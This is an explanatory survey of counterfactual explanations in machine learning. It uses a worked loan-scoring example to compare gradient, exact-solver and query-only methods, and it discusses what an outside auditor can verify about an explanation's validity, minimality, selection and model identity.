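# Counterfactual explanations in machine learning: generation, validity and external verification

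## What a counterfactual explanation claims

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes how the information a model received would have had to differ for the decision to change, for example, "with €30,000 more income, we would have approved your loan." Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) found in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that many businesses, regulators and legal scholars were converging on this as the preferred way to explain a machine-learning model's decisions. These explanations are short and read like advice, and people can use them without understanding the model.

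Readers of a counterfactual explanation usually can't see the model, so they have to trust the explanation or find a way to check it from outside. An explanation usually contains more than one claim, and how hard it is to check depends on exactly what those claims are.

### A small loan model

A model, for this purpose, is a function. It takes in features (the recorded facts about a case, usually numbers) and returns a decision. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features, counting money in thousands of euros:

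score = 0.05 × income + 0.3 × years in job − 0.1 × debt − 3

The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or above. One applicant earns €30,000 a year, has spent 2 years in her job and owes €6,000. Her score is 1.5 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 3 = −1.5, so the lender refuses her.

Each extra thousand euros of income adds 0.05 points, so €30,000 more would bring her score to exactly 0. Each extra year in the job adds 0.3, so 5 more years would have the same effect. In the usual notation, the original input is x = (30, 2, 6), and the changed inputs (60, 2, 6) and (30, 7, 6) are two counterfactuals, each written x'. Paying off the whole debt would add only 0.6 points, which isn't enough, but paying it off and earning €18,000 more would work, as would countless combinations of extra income and tenure. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, list this abundance of counterfactuals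 as a known problem, because it leaves open which one to show.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. Here it is the flat plane of combinations that score exactly 0, and both counterfactuals above lie on it. Logistic regression also has a flat boundary. A neural network's boundary is generally curved, which makes the required change harder to read from the formula.

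To call one change smaller than another, somebody has to decide how many euros equal a year. The usual recipe divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, and adds up the results:

d(x, x') = Σ |x_j − x'_j| / MAD_j

MAD_j, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature j's training values from their own median. Barocas and colleagues point out that two lenders with different training data will therefore get different exchange rates between features. One might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year on the job, and a competitor might treat $10,000 that way. If we apply the same rates in euros to the loan example, the nearer counterfactual changes even though the model and the applicant stay the same. At €5,000 to the year, the extra €30,000 counts as six years, so staying five more years is nearer. At €10,000 to the year, it counts as three,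 so the income change is nearer.

### From possible worlds to loan refusals

Philosophers debated "if it had been so, then" sentences long before anyone applied them to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces much of the modern debate to a puzzle Nelson Goodman raised in 1947 about which facts to hold fixed when imagining that something had happened differently. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only if there was oxygen in the room, the match was dry, and other conditions held, and the list of conditions has no obvious end.

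In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed what is probably still the most popular account of when a counterfactual is true. It is true if, among the possible worlds where its "if" part is true, its "then" part holds in all those closest to the actual world. Closest meant most similar, and critics soon asked which similarities count. Kit Fine imagined Nixon pressing a button that launches nuclear missiles. A world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is much more like ours than a world with a nuclear war, so the theory seemed to imply that there would have been no war. Lewis replied with a ranked list of what counts towards similarity, but that also ran into counterexamples.

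Most of these problems disappear when the counterfactual is about a model, because we stipulate that only the model's features matter and that any feature not mentioned keeps its value. Similarity is still vague, so someone has to choose a distance function to define it.

Martens and Provost (2014) brought the idea into machine learning in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. They considered a classifier that blocks ads on web pages with objectionable content, whose operators want to know why it blocked a particular page. They define an explanation as a set of words on the page such that removing all of them changes the classification but removing only some doesn't. One page was classified as adult content because of six words, including "welcome". The researchers attributed this surprising word to how such sites greet visitors and ask them to confirm their age. They also distinguish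 a minimal set from a minimum-sized one. A set of six words is minimal if removing only some of them wouldn't change the classification, even if removing a different set of two words would.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a general proposal for explaining decisions to the people they affect, with European data protection law in mind. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score when certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed constant. Companies don't want to disclose trade secrets, and a layperson couldn't follow millions of interacting variables. A counterfactual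 avoids both problems, and in their view it can still help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

Wachter and colleagues borrow the phrase "closest possible world" from philosophy but use it differently. Lewis uses closeness to choose among worlds where the "if" part already holds. If the applicant's income is €60,000, for example, the closest worlds are those where as little else as possible changes. Wachter and colleagues use closeness to choose the "if" part itself, by finding the input nearest to the applicant's that the model would approve. So "with an income of €60,000 you would have got the loan" can be true in Lewis's sense even if a smaller change would have been enough. "With a higher income you would have got the loan" is false in his sense, because the closest worlds include ones where the applicant earns only one extra euro, which would not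 have been enough.

### Feature weights and real-world causes

Many explanation tools give different information from a counterfactual explanation. Feature attribution methods, including the well-known SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), give each feature a number for how much it contributed to the model's output.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) show this with an example in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. A system has three yes/no features, A1, A2 and A3, and acts when the score A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 reaches 1. When all three features are 1, the score is 22. SHAP assigns 6 points each to A1 and A2 and 10 to A3, which makes A3 look like the main reason even though it can't affect the decision. A3 adds points only when A1 or A2 is 1, and then the score has already reached 1. The counterfactual explanation is that the decision changes if A1 and A2 both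 go to 0.

Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score fixes the first problem, giving A1 and A2 half each and A3 nothing. But a second system, which acts only when A1 and A2 are both present, gets the same weights, even though changing either one is enough to change its decision. A person therefore can't learn from the weights whether she has to change one thing or two.

In the loan model, suppose the average applicant earns €45,000, has 4 years in the job and owes €10,000. Compared with that average, this applicant's income lowered her score by 0.75 points and her short tenure lowered it by 0.6, while her low debt raised it by 0.4. She learns that income hurt her score most, but not that earning €30,000 more would have been enough.

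A counterfactual also doesn't reliably list the features that mattered. The applicant's debt takes 0.6 points off her score, but neither of the two simple counterfactuals includes it. Such omissions are serious when they involve a feature like race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. With their preferred distance measure, the counterfactuals for the two Black students changed both race and the exam score, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. A counterfactual that changes race is therefore evidence that the decision depended on race, but the absence of such a change isn't evidence that race played no part.

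A model counterfactual describes how a model's output would change with its input, not what would happen in a person's life. If a model treated Capricorns as more trustworthy, "you would have got the loan if you were a Capricorn" would be a correct explanation of the model, whether or not astrology is true. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that this narrow scope makes such statements easier to test than ordinary causal claims, because one can change the input and look at the output.

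The problem arises when someone acts on the explanation. Barocas and colleagues use almost the same case, in which an applicant raises her income by changing jobs and her length of employment resets to zero. In the loan model, a new job at €60,000 gives a score of 3 + 0 − 0.6 − 3 = −0.6, so she is refused again. She would need €72,000 in the new job, whereas a raise to €42,000 is enough if she stays in her current job for three more years. The original statement was true of the model, but it assumed that her length of employment would stay the same, and in practice it might not.

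### Who gets to see what

Wachter and colleagues wanted to spare the provider (the organisation that runs the model and issues the explanation) from having to reveal the model's inner workings. This leaves open what an auditor can examine. An auditor here is anyone outside the provider who checks the explanation, including the applicant or a court.

Internal access means seeing the model's parameters, structure or gradients, which measure how the score responds to a small change in each input. In the loan case, this amounts to having the formula. Query access means choosing inputs and seeing the resulting decisions. The auditor can enter (60, 2, 6) and get "approved" back, but doesn't see the weights. With explanation-only access, the auditor sees only decisions and explanations the provider has already issued, like an ordinary applicant with a refusal letter, and can't try new inputs.

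The auditing literature mostly classifies access as white-, grey- or black-box, but papers define black-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it as designing inputs, querying the system and analysing the outputs, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses much the same definition. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, defines it as having only inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour, and its standard case is a regulator who arrives after the fact. The term therefore covers both a regulator who can run new cases and one who has only records of old decisions and is much worse off. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs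 at least black-box access in the sense of being able to query repeatedly, which the applicant with only her letter does not have.

### Four claims in one letter

Suppose her letter reads: "If your income had been €30,000 higher, we would have approved your loan. This is the smallest change that would have been enough." A reader could find four separate claims in it.

- Validity: the model really does approve (60, 2, 6).
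- Minimality: no smaller change, by the stated measure of distance, would also have led to approval.
- Selection: this is the explanation that the lender's stated procedure ranks first, and the lender didn't pick it to suit itself.
- Identity: the model that the letter describes is the model that refused her.

Validity concerns a single input. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several notions of validity because it allows an explanation to give values for only some of the features. But if the features not mentioned keep their original values, there is only one x' to test, and one query to the right model shows whether the explanation is valid.

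Minimality means that no input nearer to x than x' would be approved. A single approval among the nearer inputs refutes the claim, but a thousand refusals don't prove it, because an untested input might be approved. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a similar asymmetry in formal logic. Showing that some change to a set of features can alter the decision takes only one witness, an input where the decision differs. An explanation in the full closest-worlds sense requires all the nearest such inputs, and the paper describes collecting them as computationally demanding and sometimes infeasible when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

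The letter is valid but, on one natural measure, not minimal. If a euro of debt counts the same as a euro of income, then clearing the €6,000 debt and earning €18,000 more is a total change of €24,000, and the model approves that too. The letter would still pass Martens and Provost's test, because it changes only one feature and no part of that change can be dropped. To check minimality, an auditor also needs the lender's distance measure, and Artelt and Hammer note that the usual weights come from the training data, which query access doesn't provide.

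In practice, too, a counterfactual can have one of the two properties without the other. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports on language models that produced counterfactuals for their own decisions. On an income dataset, 97% of their counterfactuals were valid on average, but this fell to 36% when the prompt asked for minimal changes.

Testing a counterfactual can't verify how the provider selected it, because selection is a matter of the provider's conduct. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as showing one explanation while withholding others that an agreed criterion would prefer. If the lender has announced that it considers changes to one feature at a time and ranks them by distance, counting €5,000 of income as equal to one year in a job, then the letter should have told the applicant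 about the five years in her job rather than her income. The lender may prefer not to reveal how heavily it weighs tenure. The statement about income is still true, and she could confirm it by query without discovering the substitution. To detect it, someone has to know both the ranking rule and the other explanations available.

The remaining claim is identity, that the model being queried is the one that made the decision. The other claims depend on it. Barocas and colleagues observe that lenders routinely retrain credit models, so the model an auditor queries in June may not be the one that refused the applicant in March. A dishonest provider could also keep a separate model for auditors. Querying alone can't establish identity, because the provider decides which model receives the queries.

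## Computing counterfactuals from inside the model

To put a counterfactual in a letter to an applicant, a lender must first solve a constrained optimisation problem. It has to find, among all the inputs the model would approve, the one nearest to the applicant's.

minimise d(x, x') over x', subject to f(x') being the desired decision

The lender can limit which changes are allowed, for example by ruling out a lower age. The difficulty of finding a counterfactual depends mostly on the model. For a linear model, it takes a few lines of arithmetic. Many neural networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) note in *DASH* that finding the nearest counterfactual for these networks is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method stays fast on all of them as they grow.

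The methods below all rely on internal access. Someone who can only submit queries has to search by trial, which is a different problem.

### Two nearest answers for one applicant

In the loan model, the applicant is 1.5 points short. Suppose the median absolute deviations in the lender's training data are €10,000 for income, 2 years for time in the job and €5,000 for debt. If each deviation counts as one unit, an extra unit of income adds 0.5 points, an extra unit of time in the job adds 0.6, and one less unit of debt adds 0.5.

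If distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest counterfactual changes only the feature that gives the most points per unit. That feature is tenure, which must rise by 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5 units, or 5 years, giving (30, 7, 6). Changing income alone would take 3 units, and any mixture that includes income or debt would take more than 2.5.

Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares, gives a different answer. Squaring makes one big change expensive and several small ones cheap, so it pays to spread the effort. The shortest path from a point to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, which means that each feature moves in proportion to its weight:

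1.5 / (0.5² + 0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.744

Multiplying this by the three weights gives 0.872 units of income, 1.047 of tenure and 0.872 of debt. In ordinary terms, she needs about €8,721 more income, 2.09 more years in the job and €4,360 less debt.

One model and one applicant therefore have two different "nearest" counterfactuals, and the lender could truthfully describe either as the smallest change. The three-part change has a Euclidean length of 1.62 units, against 2.5 for the five-year change, but its parts sum to 2.79 units, so the five-year change is smaller by that measure. A third common measure counts only the largest single change, and the nearest counterfactual under it changes all three features by 0.94 units each.

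Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in their law-school network. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the search tended to change a student's earlier grade average, because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores and even a drastic change in them adds little distance. After the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6 and another's had 8.4. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation fixed this.

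### Following the gradient

Because a neural network's boundary isn't flat, there is no single perpendicular to compute. Wachter and colleagues replace the condition on the decision with a penalty and minimise

λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here f(x') is the model's score for the changed input, y' is the target score, and d is the weighted sum of changes. The first term grows as the score moves away from the target, the second grows with the size of the change, and λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

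A developer trains a network by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on fixed data. The search for a counterfactual works in a similar way, but it adjusts the input while the weights stay fixed. It uses the gradient to take a small step in the direction that reduces the total, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Wachter and colleagues used a standard optimiser called Adam, but they say that any optimiser that can train the model seems to work equally well.

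In the loan model, the target score is 0. If λ is below about 0.56, no change lowers the objective, so the best x' is the original application. The minimum is at 2.2 extra years in the job when λ = 1, 4.7 years when λ = 10, and 4.97 years when λ = 100. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the result is close enough to the target. But for every finite λ the score stays slightly below 0, and the lender would still refuse the applicant. In their diabetes example, they also missed the target slightly, reporting counterfactuals that scored 0.51 when they had aimed for a risk score of exactly 0.5. A careful provider would aim a little past the boundary and then check the result by running it through the model.

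The search can also get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. This helps, but another start might still find a closer counterfactual.

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) builds on this objective with a method called DiCE. A single counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it, so DiCE searches for k counterfactuals at once. It minimises the average penalty for missing the desired decision, plus λ₁ times the average distance from the original input, minus λ₂ times a measure of the set's diversity.

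The diversity measure is the determinant of a matrix of similarities, where the similarity of two counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For a pair with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². The two counterfactuals in the loan example, €30,000 more income and 5 more years, are 5.5 units apart by the summed distance, so s is 0.15 and the determinant is 0.98. If the pair were 5 more years and 5.2 more years, s would be 0.91 and the determinant 0.17. Two identical counterfactuals would give 0. The gradient of this term pushes the counterfactuals apart, while the distance term pulls them towards x. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) still uses a similar determinant term.

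DiCE also replaces the squared gap with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the score is past the boundary by a fixed margin and stays there. The squared gap penalizes a score for going past the target, even though any score on the right side of the boundary would do. Requiring a margin makes valid results more likely but increases their distance from the original input. If the loan score were the raw output that DiCE works with, the penalty would vanish only at a score of 1, which takes 8.3 extra years instead of 5. Afterwards, DiCE returns features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision holds.

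The search runs for at most 5,000 steps from random starting points. In the 2019 tests nearly all the counterfactuals were valid, but Mothilal and colleagues say the search may not always reach the desired decision, because the objective isn't convex (it can have several dips). The procedure also doesn't establish that the results are the nearest available.

Gradient methods also need a model that has useful gradients. The score of a decision tree stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *DISCOVER* (2026) points out that even a smooth model can lose its gradients when the surrounding system first sorts inputs into bands or applies rules, as many deployed systems for tabular data do. Categories such as occupation are also difficult because they have no intermediate values. DiCE gives each category a number between 0 and 1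 during the search and picks the category with the largest number at the end. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) instead uses a smooth approximation to choosing a category, which lets gradients pass through the choice and becomes more accurate as a temperature setting falls.

DASH, the October 2026 method from Pal and colleagues, gets much more information from the network's internals. It begins by changing one feature at a time. From the weights it computes L_j, a limit on how fast the score can change as feature j changes. If the score is short by Δ, a change to feature j alone must be at least Δ / L_j to make up the difference. In the loan model the limit for tenure is 0.3 points a year, so adding fewer than 5 years can't be enough, and the search can skip those values.

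DASH then treats the network as linear around each promising point and jumps to where the boundary would be under that assumption. The estimate is exact whenever the jump stays within one linear piece of the network. The method tests these candidates in batches, keeps the best valid one and tries to shorten its distance from the original input by repeated halving. It returns only points it has checked against the model, so any result is valid.

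Pal and colleagues tested DASH on 9,000 cases from four tabular datasets, with networks 2 to 32 layers deep. DASH came within 5% of the shortest valid distance found by any of the heuristics in 94.6% of cases, compared with 41.1% for the best rival, and its median search took 0.06 seconds. An exact solver with a time limit certified the true minimum in only 3,448 cases, and DASH was within 1% of that minimum in 82.7% of them. The other 5,552 cases have no certified minimum for comparison, so DASH may have missed much closer counterfactuals there.

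### Proving that nothing nearer exists

When a gradient search fails, it could be because no counterfactual exists or because the search missed it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, wanted to be able to tell these apart, since a person whom no permitted change could help is in a very different position from one with a hard road ahead. For a linear model they write the problem as an integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. The coefficients go in directly. For the loan applicant the central condition is

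0.05 × income change + 0.3 × tenure change − 0.1 × debt change ≥ 1.5

Each feature has a list of permitted changes, each with its own penalty, and yes/no variables record which change the solver picks. The solver then returns the lowest-penalty combination that meets the condition or proves that no combination does.

Suppose the applicant can raise her income by at most €10,000, stay one more year and clear her debt. Together these add 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.4 points. She needs 1.5, so the solver would prove that no permitted action leads to approval. In experiments by Ustun and colleagues, it took under 0.1 seconds to find an action or prove that there was none. The proof covers only the changes on the list, so a coarse grid or an overly strict limit could hide a real option. Ustun and colleagues show that a suitably fine grid avoids the first problem, but avoiding overly strict limits depends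 on whoever sets them.

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, borrowed tools from software verification to handle more kinds of model. Their method, MACE, translates both the whole model and the distance into logical formulas. A path through a decision tree becomes a list of conditions joined by "and". A ReLU becomes the condition that either its input is at least zero and its output equals the input, or its input is negative and its output is zero. A satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none do, can then determine whether any input within distance δ receives the desired decision.

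MACE narrows δ down by halving. Take the loan model with the summed distance, and suppose the answer lies somewhere between 0 and 4 units. The search would go like this:

- Within 2 units there is no solution, because 2 units can add at most 1.2 points. The minimum must be more than 2.
- Within 3 units there is a solution, such as €30,000 more income.
- Within 2.5 units there is also one, the 5 extra years.
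- Within 2.25 units there is none, since the most she could gain is 1.35 points.

The true minimum is now between 2.25 and 2.5. Twelve such questions would narrow the range to about a thousandth of a unit, which is less than a day of employment. At the end, MACE returns a counterfactual and a lower bound. Unlike gradient methods, it also guarantees that no counterfactual exists within that bound, because the solver has proved it.

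Karimi and colleagues use "model-agnostic" in their title to mean that the method works for many types of model. It still needs the complete model, because the solver works from the model's formula instead of sampling its outputs. The method was also slow, and their neural networks had only two hidden layers of ten neurons, which was tiny even in 2019.

Much of this work came to use mixed-integer programming, which combines whole-number variables with continuous ones. For a neural network, each ReLU gets a yes/no variable for whether it is on or off. The network is linear once all of these are fixed, so the solver searches the on/off patterns, discarding whole groups that can't beat the best counterfactual so far. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) applied this to neural networks. *CONFEX* (2025), which uses the same approach as its baseline, says it works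 for linear classifiers, ReLU networks and decision trees. It can also handle a sigmoid or softmax (functions that turn scores into probabilities) in the last layer, because the decision can be read from the scores before it. If a valid counterfactual exists, the solver is guaranteed to return the nearest one, given enough time. The main weakness is how long this can take, as the 5,552 uncertified cases in Pal and colleagues' experiment suggest.

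### Tree ensembles

Exact methods have worked best on tree ensembles, which add up the votes or scores of many decision trees. Tree ensembles remain among the strongest models for tabular data, including credit data, so they are probably the most important case for a loan letter.

A tree ensemble can distinguish inputs only by the thresholds in its trees. If a lender's trees split income only at €35,000, €48,000 and €60,000, the model treats an income of €36,000 the same as one of €47,000. A search can therefore consider four income intervals instead of infinitely many incomes, without missing any possible prediction.

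By 2015, researchers were writing the search for counterfactuals in tree ensembles as a mixed-integer program, with a yes/no variable for every interval and every leaf (the end point of a path through a tree). *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) uses exponentially fewer yes/no variables by recording only whether the path turns left or right at each depth of each tree. This reduced the solving time to seconds for ensembles with hundreds of trees.

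*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint programming, which works with the intervals directly. The solver picks one interval per feature and one leaf per tree, minimizing the total cost while keeping the choices consistent and ensuring that the leaf scores add up to the desired decision by a small margin. The method uses every threshold, leaf score and tree weight. On one common type of ensemble with 100 trees, the median time to a proven optimum ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for Parmentier and Vidal's program. For ensembles in which each tree casts one whole vote, an encoding in pure yes/no logic was usually even faster. MACE came first in one of 3,380 comparisons.

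Constraint and mixed-integer solvers are also useful when they run out of time. They keep the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the minimum, so the provider knows how far from optimal the result could be.

Another method, *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026), does most of its computation before anyone requests a counterfactual. It divides the input space into boxes within which the ensemble's decision never changes, and indexes the boxes so that a search can skip distant groups of them. The nearest counterfactual is the closest point of the nearest box with the desired decision. With 100 trees, preparation took between 0.2 seconds and about nine minutes, depending on the dataset. Finding a thousand counterfactuals, each proven to be the nearest, then took between 1.4 and 45 seconds, compared with between ten minutes and twelve hours for Parmentier and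 Vidal's program.

A provider that skips the proof risks returning a counterfactual that is farther away than necessary, or missing one that exists. In the same experiment, DiCE's gradient-free mode, which ignores the structure of the trees, returned counterfactuals that were on average up to 4.8 times as far away as necessary. On one dataset it found none for 16.6% of the cases, and an older method designed for trees failed on between 41% and 93%, although all of those cases had a valid counterfactual.

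The same solvers can also certify that an explanation holds over a whole region of inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues compute such explanations for tree ensembles and ReLU networks. Each explanation lists some features that must change and some that must stay the same, and leaves the rest free. Suppose the lender accepts applications only from people with debts of up to €12,000. Then "with 9 years in your job and the same income, you would have been approved" is true whatever the applicant owes, because her score can't fall below 0. This guarantee requires seven more years in her job instead of five.

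### Who holds the proof

| Method | Internals it uses | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation for a linear model | All weights | The nearest counterfactual |
| Gradient descent (Wachter and colleagues) | Gradients | Neither validity nor minimality |
| DiCE, gradient version (Mothilal and colleagues) | Gradients | Neither validity nor minimality |
| DASH (Pal and colleagues) | Weights and gradients | Validity of anything it returns |
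| Integer programming for linear models (Ustun and colleagues) | All coefficients | The cheapest permitted change, or proof that there is none |
| MACE (Karimi and colleagues) | The complete model, as a formula | Validity, and a proven lower bound on the distance |
| Mixed-integer programming for ReLU networks (*CONFEX*) | All weights | The nearest counterfactual, if the solver finishes |
| Exact search in tree ensembles (Parmentier and Vidal; Khouna and colleagues) | All thresholds, leaf scores and tree weights | The nearest counterfactual, if the solver finishes |
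| Region explanations (Ignatiev and colleagues) | The complete model | The decision across a whole region, but not the shortest distance |

Every method in the table that certifies minimality uses the complete model. Proving that no nearer counterfactual exists means ruling out a whole region of inputs at once, and the model's internals make this possible. The proof is short for the loan model with the summed distance. Each unit of change adds at most 0.6 points, so a change of less than 2.5 units can't add 1.5 points. But this proof discloses the lender's largest weight, and a proof for a neural network or an ensemble would involve much more of the model.

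A lender that wants to keep its model secret will therefore send the applicant the result without the proof that it is minimal. The lender might tell her that five more years in her job would have been enough and that this is the smallest sufficient change. A query could confirm the first claim, but she has to trust the lender on the second. Even a lender that has run an exact solver can't easily show her that the second claim is true without disclosing the model or producing some kind of cryptographic proof.

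The lender may not have proof that its counterfactual is the smallest either. It could find a valid one with a fast heuristic and call it the smallest in good faith. This is hard to excuse for tree ensembles, where an exact answer now often takes seconds, but for deep networks an exact answer may be infeasible. Khouna, Emine and colleagues add that the errors of heuristics can fall unevenly, so that one applicant is told to make a change close to the minimum while another is told to make one several times larger than she needs. Neither applicant could tell from the letter alone how close the change was to the minimum.

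## Computing counterfactuals from queries alone

Someone with only query access can't follow the model's gradient or give its formula to a solver. They have to choose which inputs to try, and even three features allow too many combinations to test them all.

### Searching outwards in shells

*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents Growing Spheres, a method for a user who knows nothing about the classifier and has no data except the case she wants explained. The algorithm submits random points from a small ball around the original input to the classifier. If any of them gets the other decision, it halves the radius and samples again, in case there is a closer one. Once no sampled point does, it samples successive thin shells outside the ball until it finds a point that gets the other decision. It keeps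 the closest such point and restores features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, for as long as the point still gets that decision.

In the loan model, the nearest approved input is a Euclidean distance of 1.62 units from the applicant, with each feature measured in median absolute deviations. The model therefore refuses every point within 1.5 units. It approves about 4% of random points in a shell from 1.5 to 2 units. Among 10,000 random points in that shell, the closest approved one would typically be about 1% farther away than the true minimum. Because that point is barely past the boundary, restoring any one feature to its original value would lead to a refusal, so the counterfactual would change all three features.

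The search gets much harder with more features. Laugel and colleagues tested the method on a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicts from 58 features whether a news article will be popular. For 80% of the test articles, the explanation changed nine features or fewer, short enough to read. But in 58 dimensions, very few random directions lead almost directly towards the boundary. If the boundary were flat, a batch of 10,000 random points would typically contain none across it until the search was about twice as far out as the nearest counterfactual.

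### Breeding better candidates

A genetic algorithm improves a set of candidates over many generations. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) starts with random inputs that get the desired decision. In each generation, the algorithm favours the candidates closest to the original input, randomly changes some of their values (mutation) and exchanges values between others (crossover). It then discards any candidate that no longer gets the desired decision.

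Suppose two candidate counterfactuals for the loan applicant are (75, 2, 6) and (30, 9, 11). The model approves both, and both are 4.5 units from the applicant by the summed distance. Swapping their debts gives two new candidates, one of which is (30, 9, 6). The model approves it too, and it is 3.5 units away. A mutation might then lower its nine years to eight.

CERTIFAI rewards only closeness, and *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) criticises it for ignoring properties such as how many features change. In *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) use a method called MOC to look for candidates that reach the desired prediction, stay close to the original, change few features and resemble a real case. MOC treats these as four separate goals instead of adding them into one score. It returns every candidate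 unless another is at least as good on all four goals and better on at least one.

The desired prediction is only one of MOC's goals, so some of the candidates it returns don't achieve that prediction. In a credit example, 82 of the 136 candidates reached the required probability of being a good risk. A user has to filter out the rest, which is easy because the search has already recorded their predictions.

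### Borrowing values from other cases

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) avoids most of this searching by using past cases. It finds the most similar past case that got the other decision and that the model classified correctly, then copies values from that case into the original input, one feature at a time. At each step it tries every remaining feature and keeps the best copy, for example the one that raises the score most. The process always ends in a counterfactual, because copying every feature reproduces the past case.

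Suppose the most similar successful applicant earned €45,000, had 8 years in her job, owed €2,000 and repaid her loan. Copying her income gives a score of −0.75, copying her debt gives −1.1, and copying her tenure gives 0.3. NICE stops there, after three queries, and returns the explanation that six more years in the job would have been enough. Five more years would also have been enough, but NICE can't find this smaller change because it uses only the values of the two applicants.

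In tests on 40 datasets, NICE found a counterfactual for every case. The version that tries to change few features took an average of 15 milliseconds per case on neural networks. DiCE, which Brughmans and colleagues ran without gradients, took more than two minutes and found a counterfactual for 70% of cases.

The DiCE software offers several gradient-free modes, the simplest of which is random sampling. It makes copies of the real application and replaces one feature in each with a random value from the permitted range. If too few copies are approved, it changes another feature in each, repeating as needed. For the loan applicant, one run might raise income to €94,000 and another might raise time in the job to 22 years. Either change would lead to approval but would be far larger than necessary unless a later step trimmed it.

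### What these searches leave open

One query to the model can confirm that any one of these counterfactuals changes the prediction. The methods generally cannot show that it is the nearest, because, unlike the exact solvers, they rule out only the points queried.

Access to a model's parameters matters even for simple models. Dandl and colleagues compared MOC, which only queries the model, with Ustun and colleagues' integer-programming method on logistic regression, where the integer program can use the coefficients. Its counterfactuals were often closer to the original input but did worse on MOC's other goals.

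A random search can also return different counterfactuals for the same refusal if it is run with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator), and each of them can be valid. NICE has no random step, but its answer depends on which past cases are in its data.

### How many queries a guarantee takes

A searcher can learn more from queries if they know something about the model's shape. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the model is monotone, meaning that each feature has a direction in which changing it never lowers the model's output. The loan model is monotone because more income, more tenure and less debt never lower the score. The paper also measures distance by the number of features that change, so an extra euro of income counts the same as an extra million.

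Under these assumptions, the obvious method is to set each feature in turn to its most favourable value, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on until the decision switches. This finds a change to the fewest possible features, but it can take 166,750 queries when there are 100 features and three must change. In general, the number of queries grows as d^O(Δ), where d is the number of features and Δ is the number that must change.

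Blanc and colleagues reduce this to

S^O(Δ) · log d

S is the model's sensitivity, the largest number of features that could each flip the decision on their own for any single input. It is often much smaller than d. The O hides a constant, so the formula describes growth rather than an exact count. If S and Δ stay fixed while the number of features rises from 100 to 10,000, log d doubles, whereas the number of possible groups of three features grows about a millionfold.

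The algorithm uses queries to trace the applicant's path through a decision tree equivalent to the model, without building the whole tree. The features on that path determine the decision, so any counterfactual must change at least one of them. The algorithm tries each of those changes, follows the new path and repeats, which lets it skip the many features that never appear on these paths. With high probability, it finds every set of features that gives a smallest counterfactual.

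Finding how much a feature must change takes a separate search, which is easy when only one feature changes. If the applicant's income could be anything up to €1 million, about 20 queries that repeatedly halve the range would find the €60,000 threshold to the nearest euro. In a monotone model, a refusal at €59,999 means every lower income would also be refused, so these queries prove that no smaller raise would have been enough by itself. An outsider who can't see the model usually has to trust that it is monotone.

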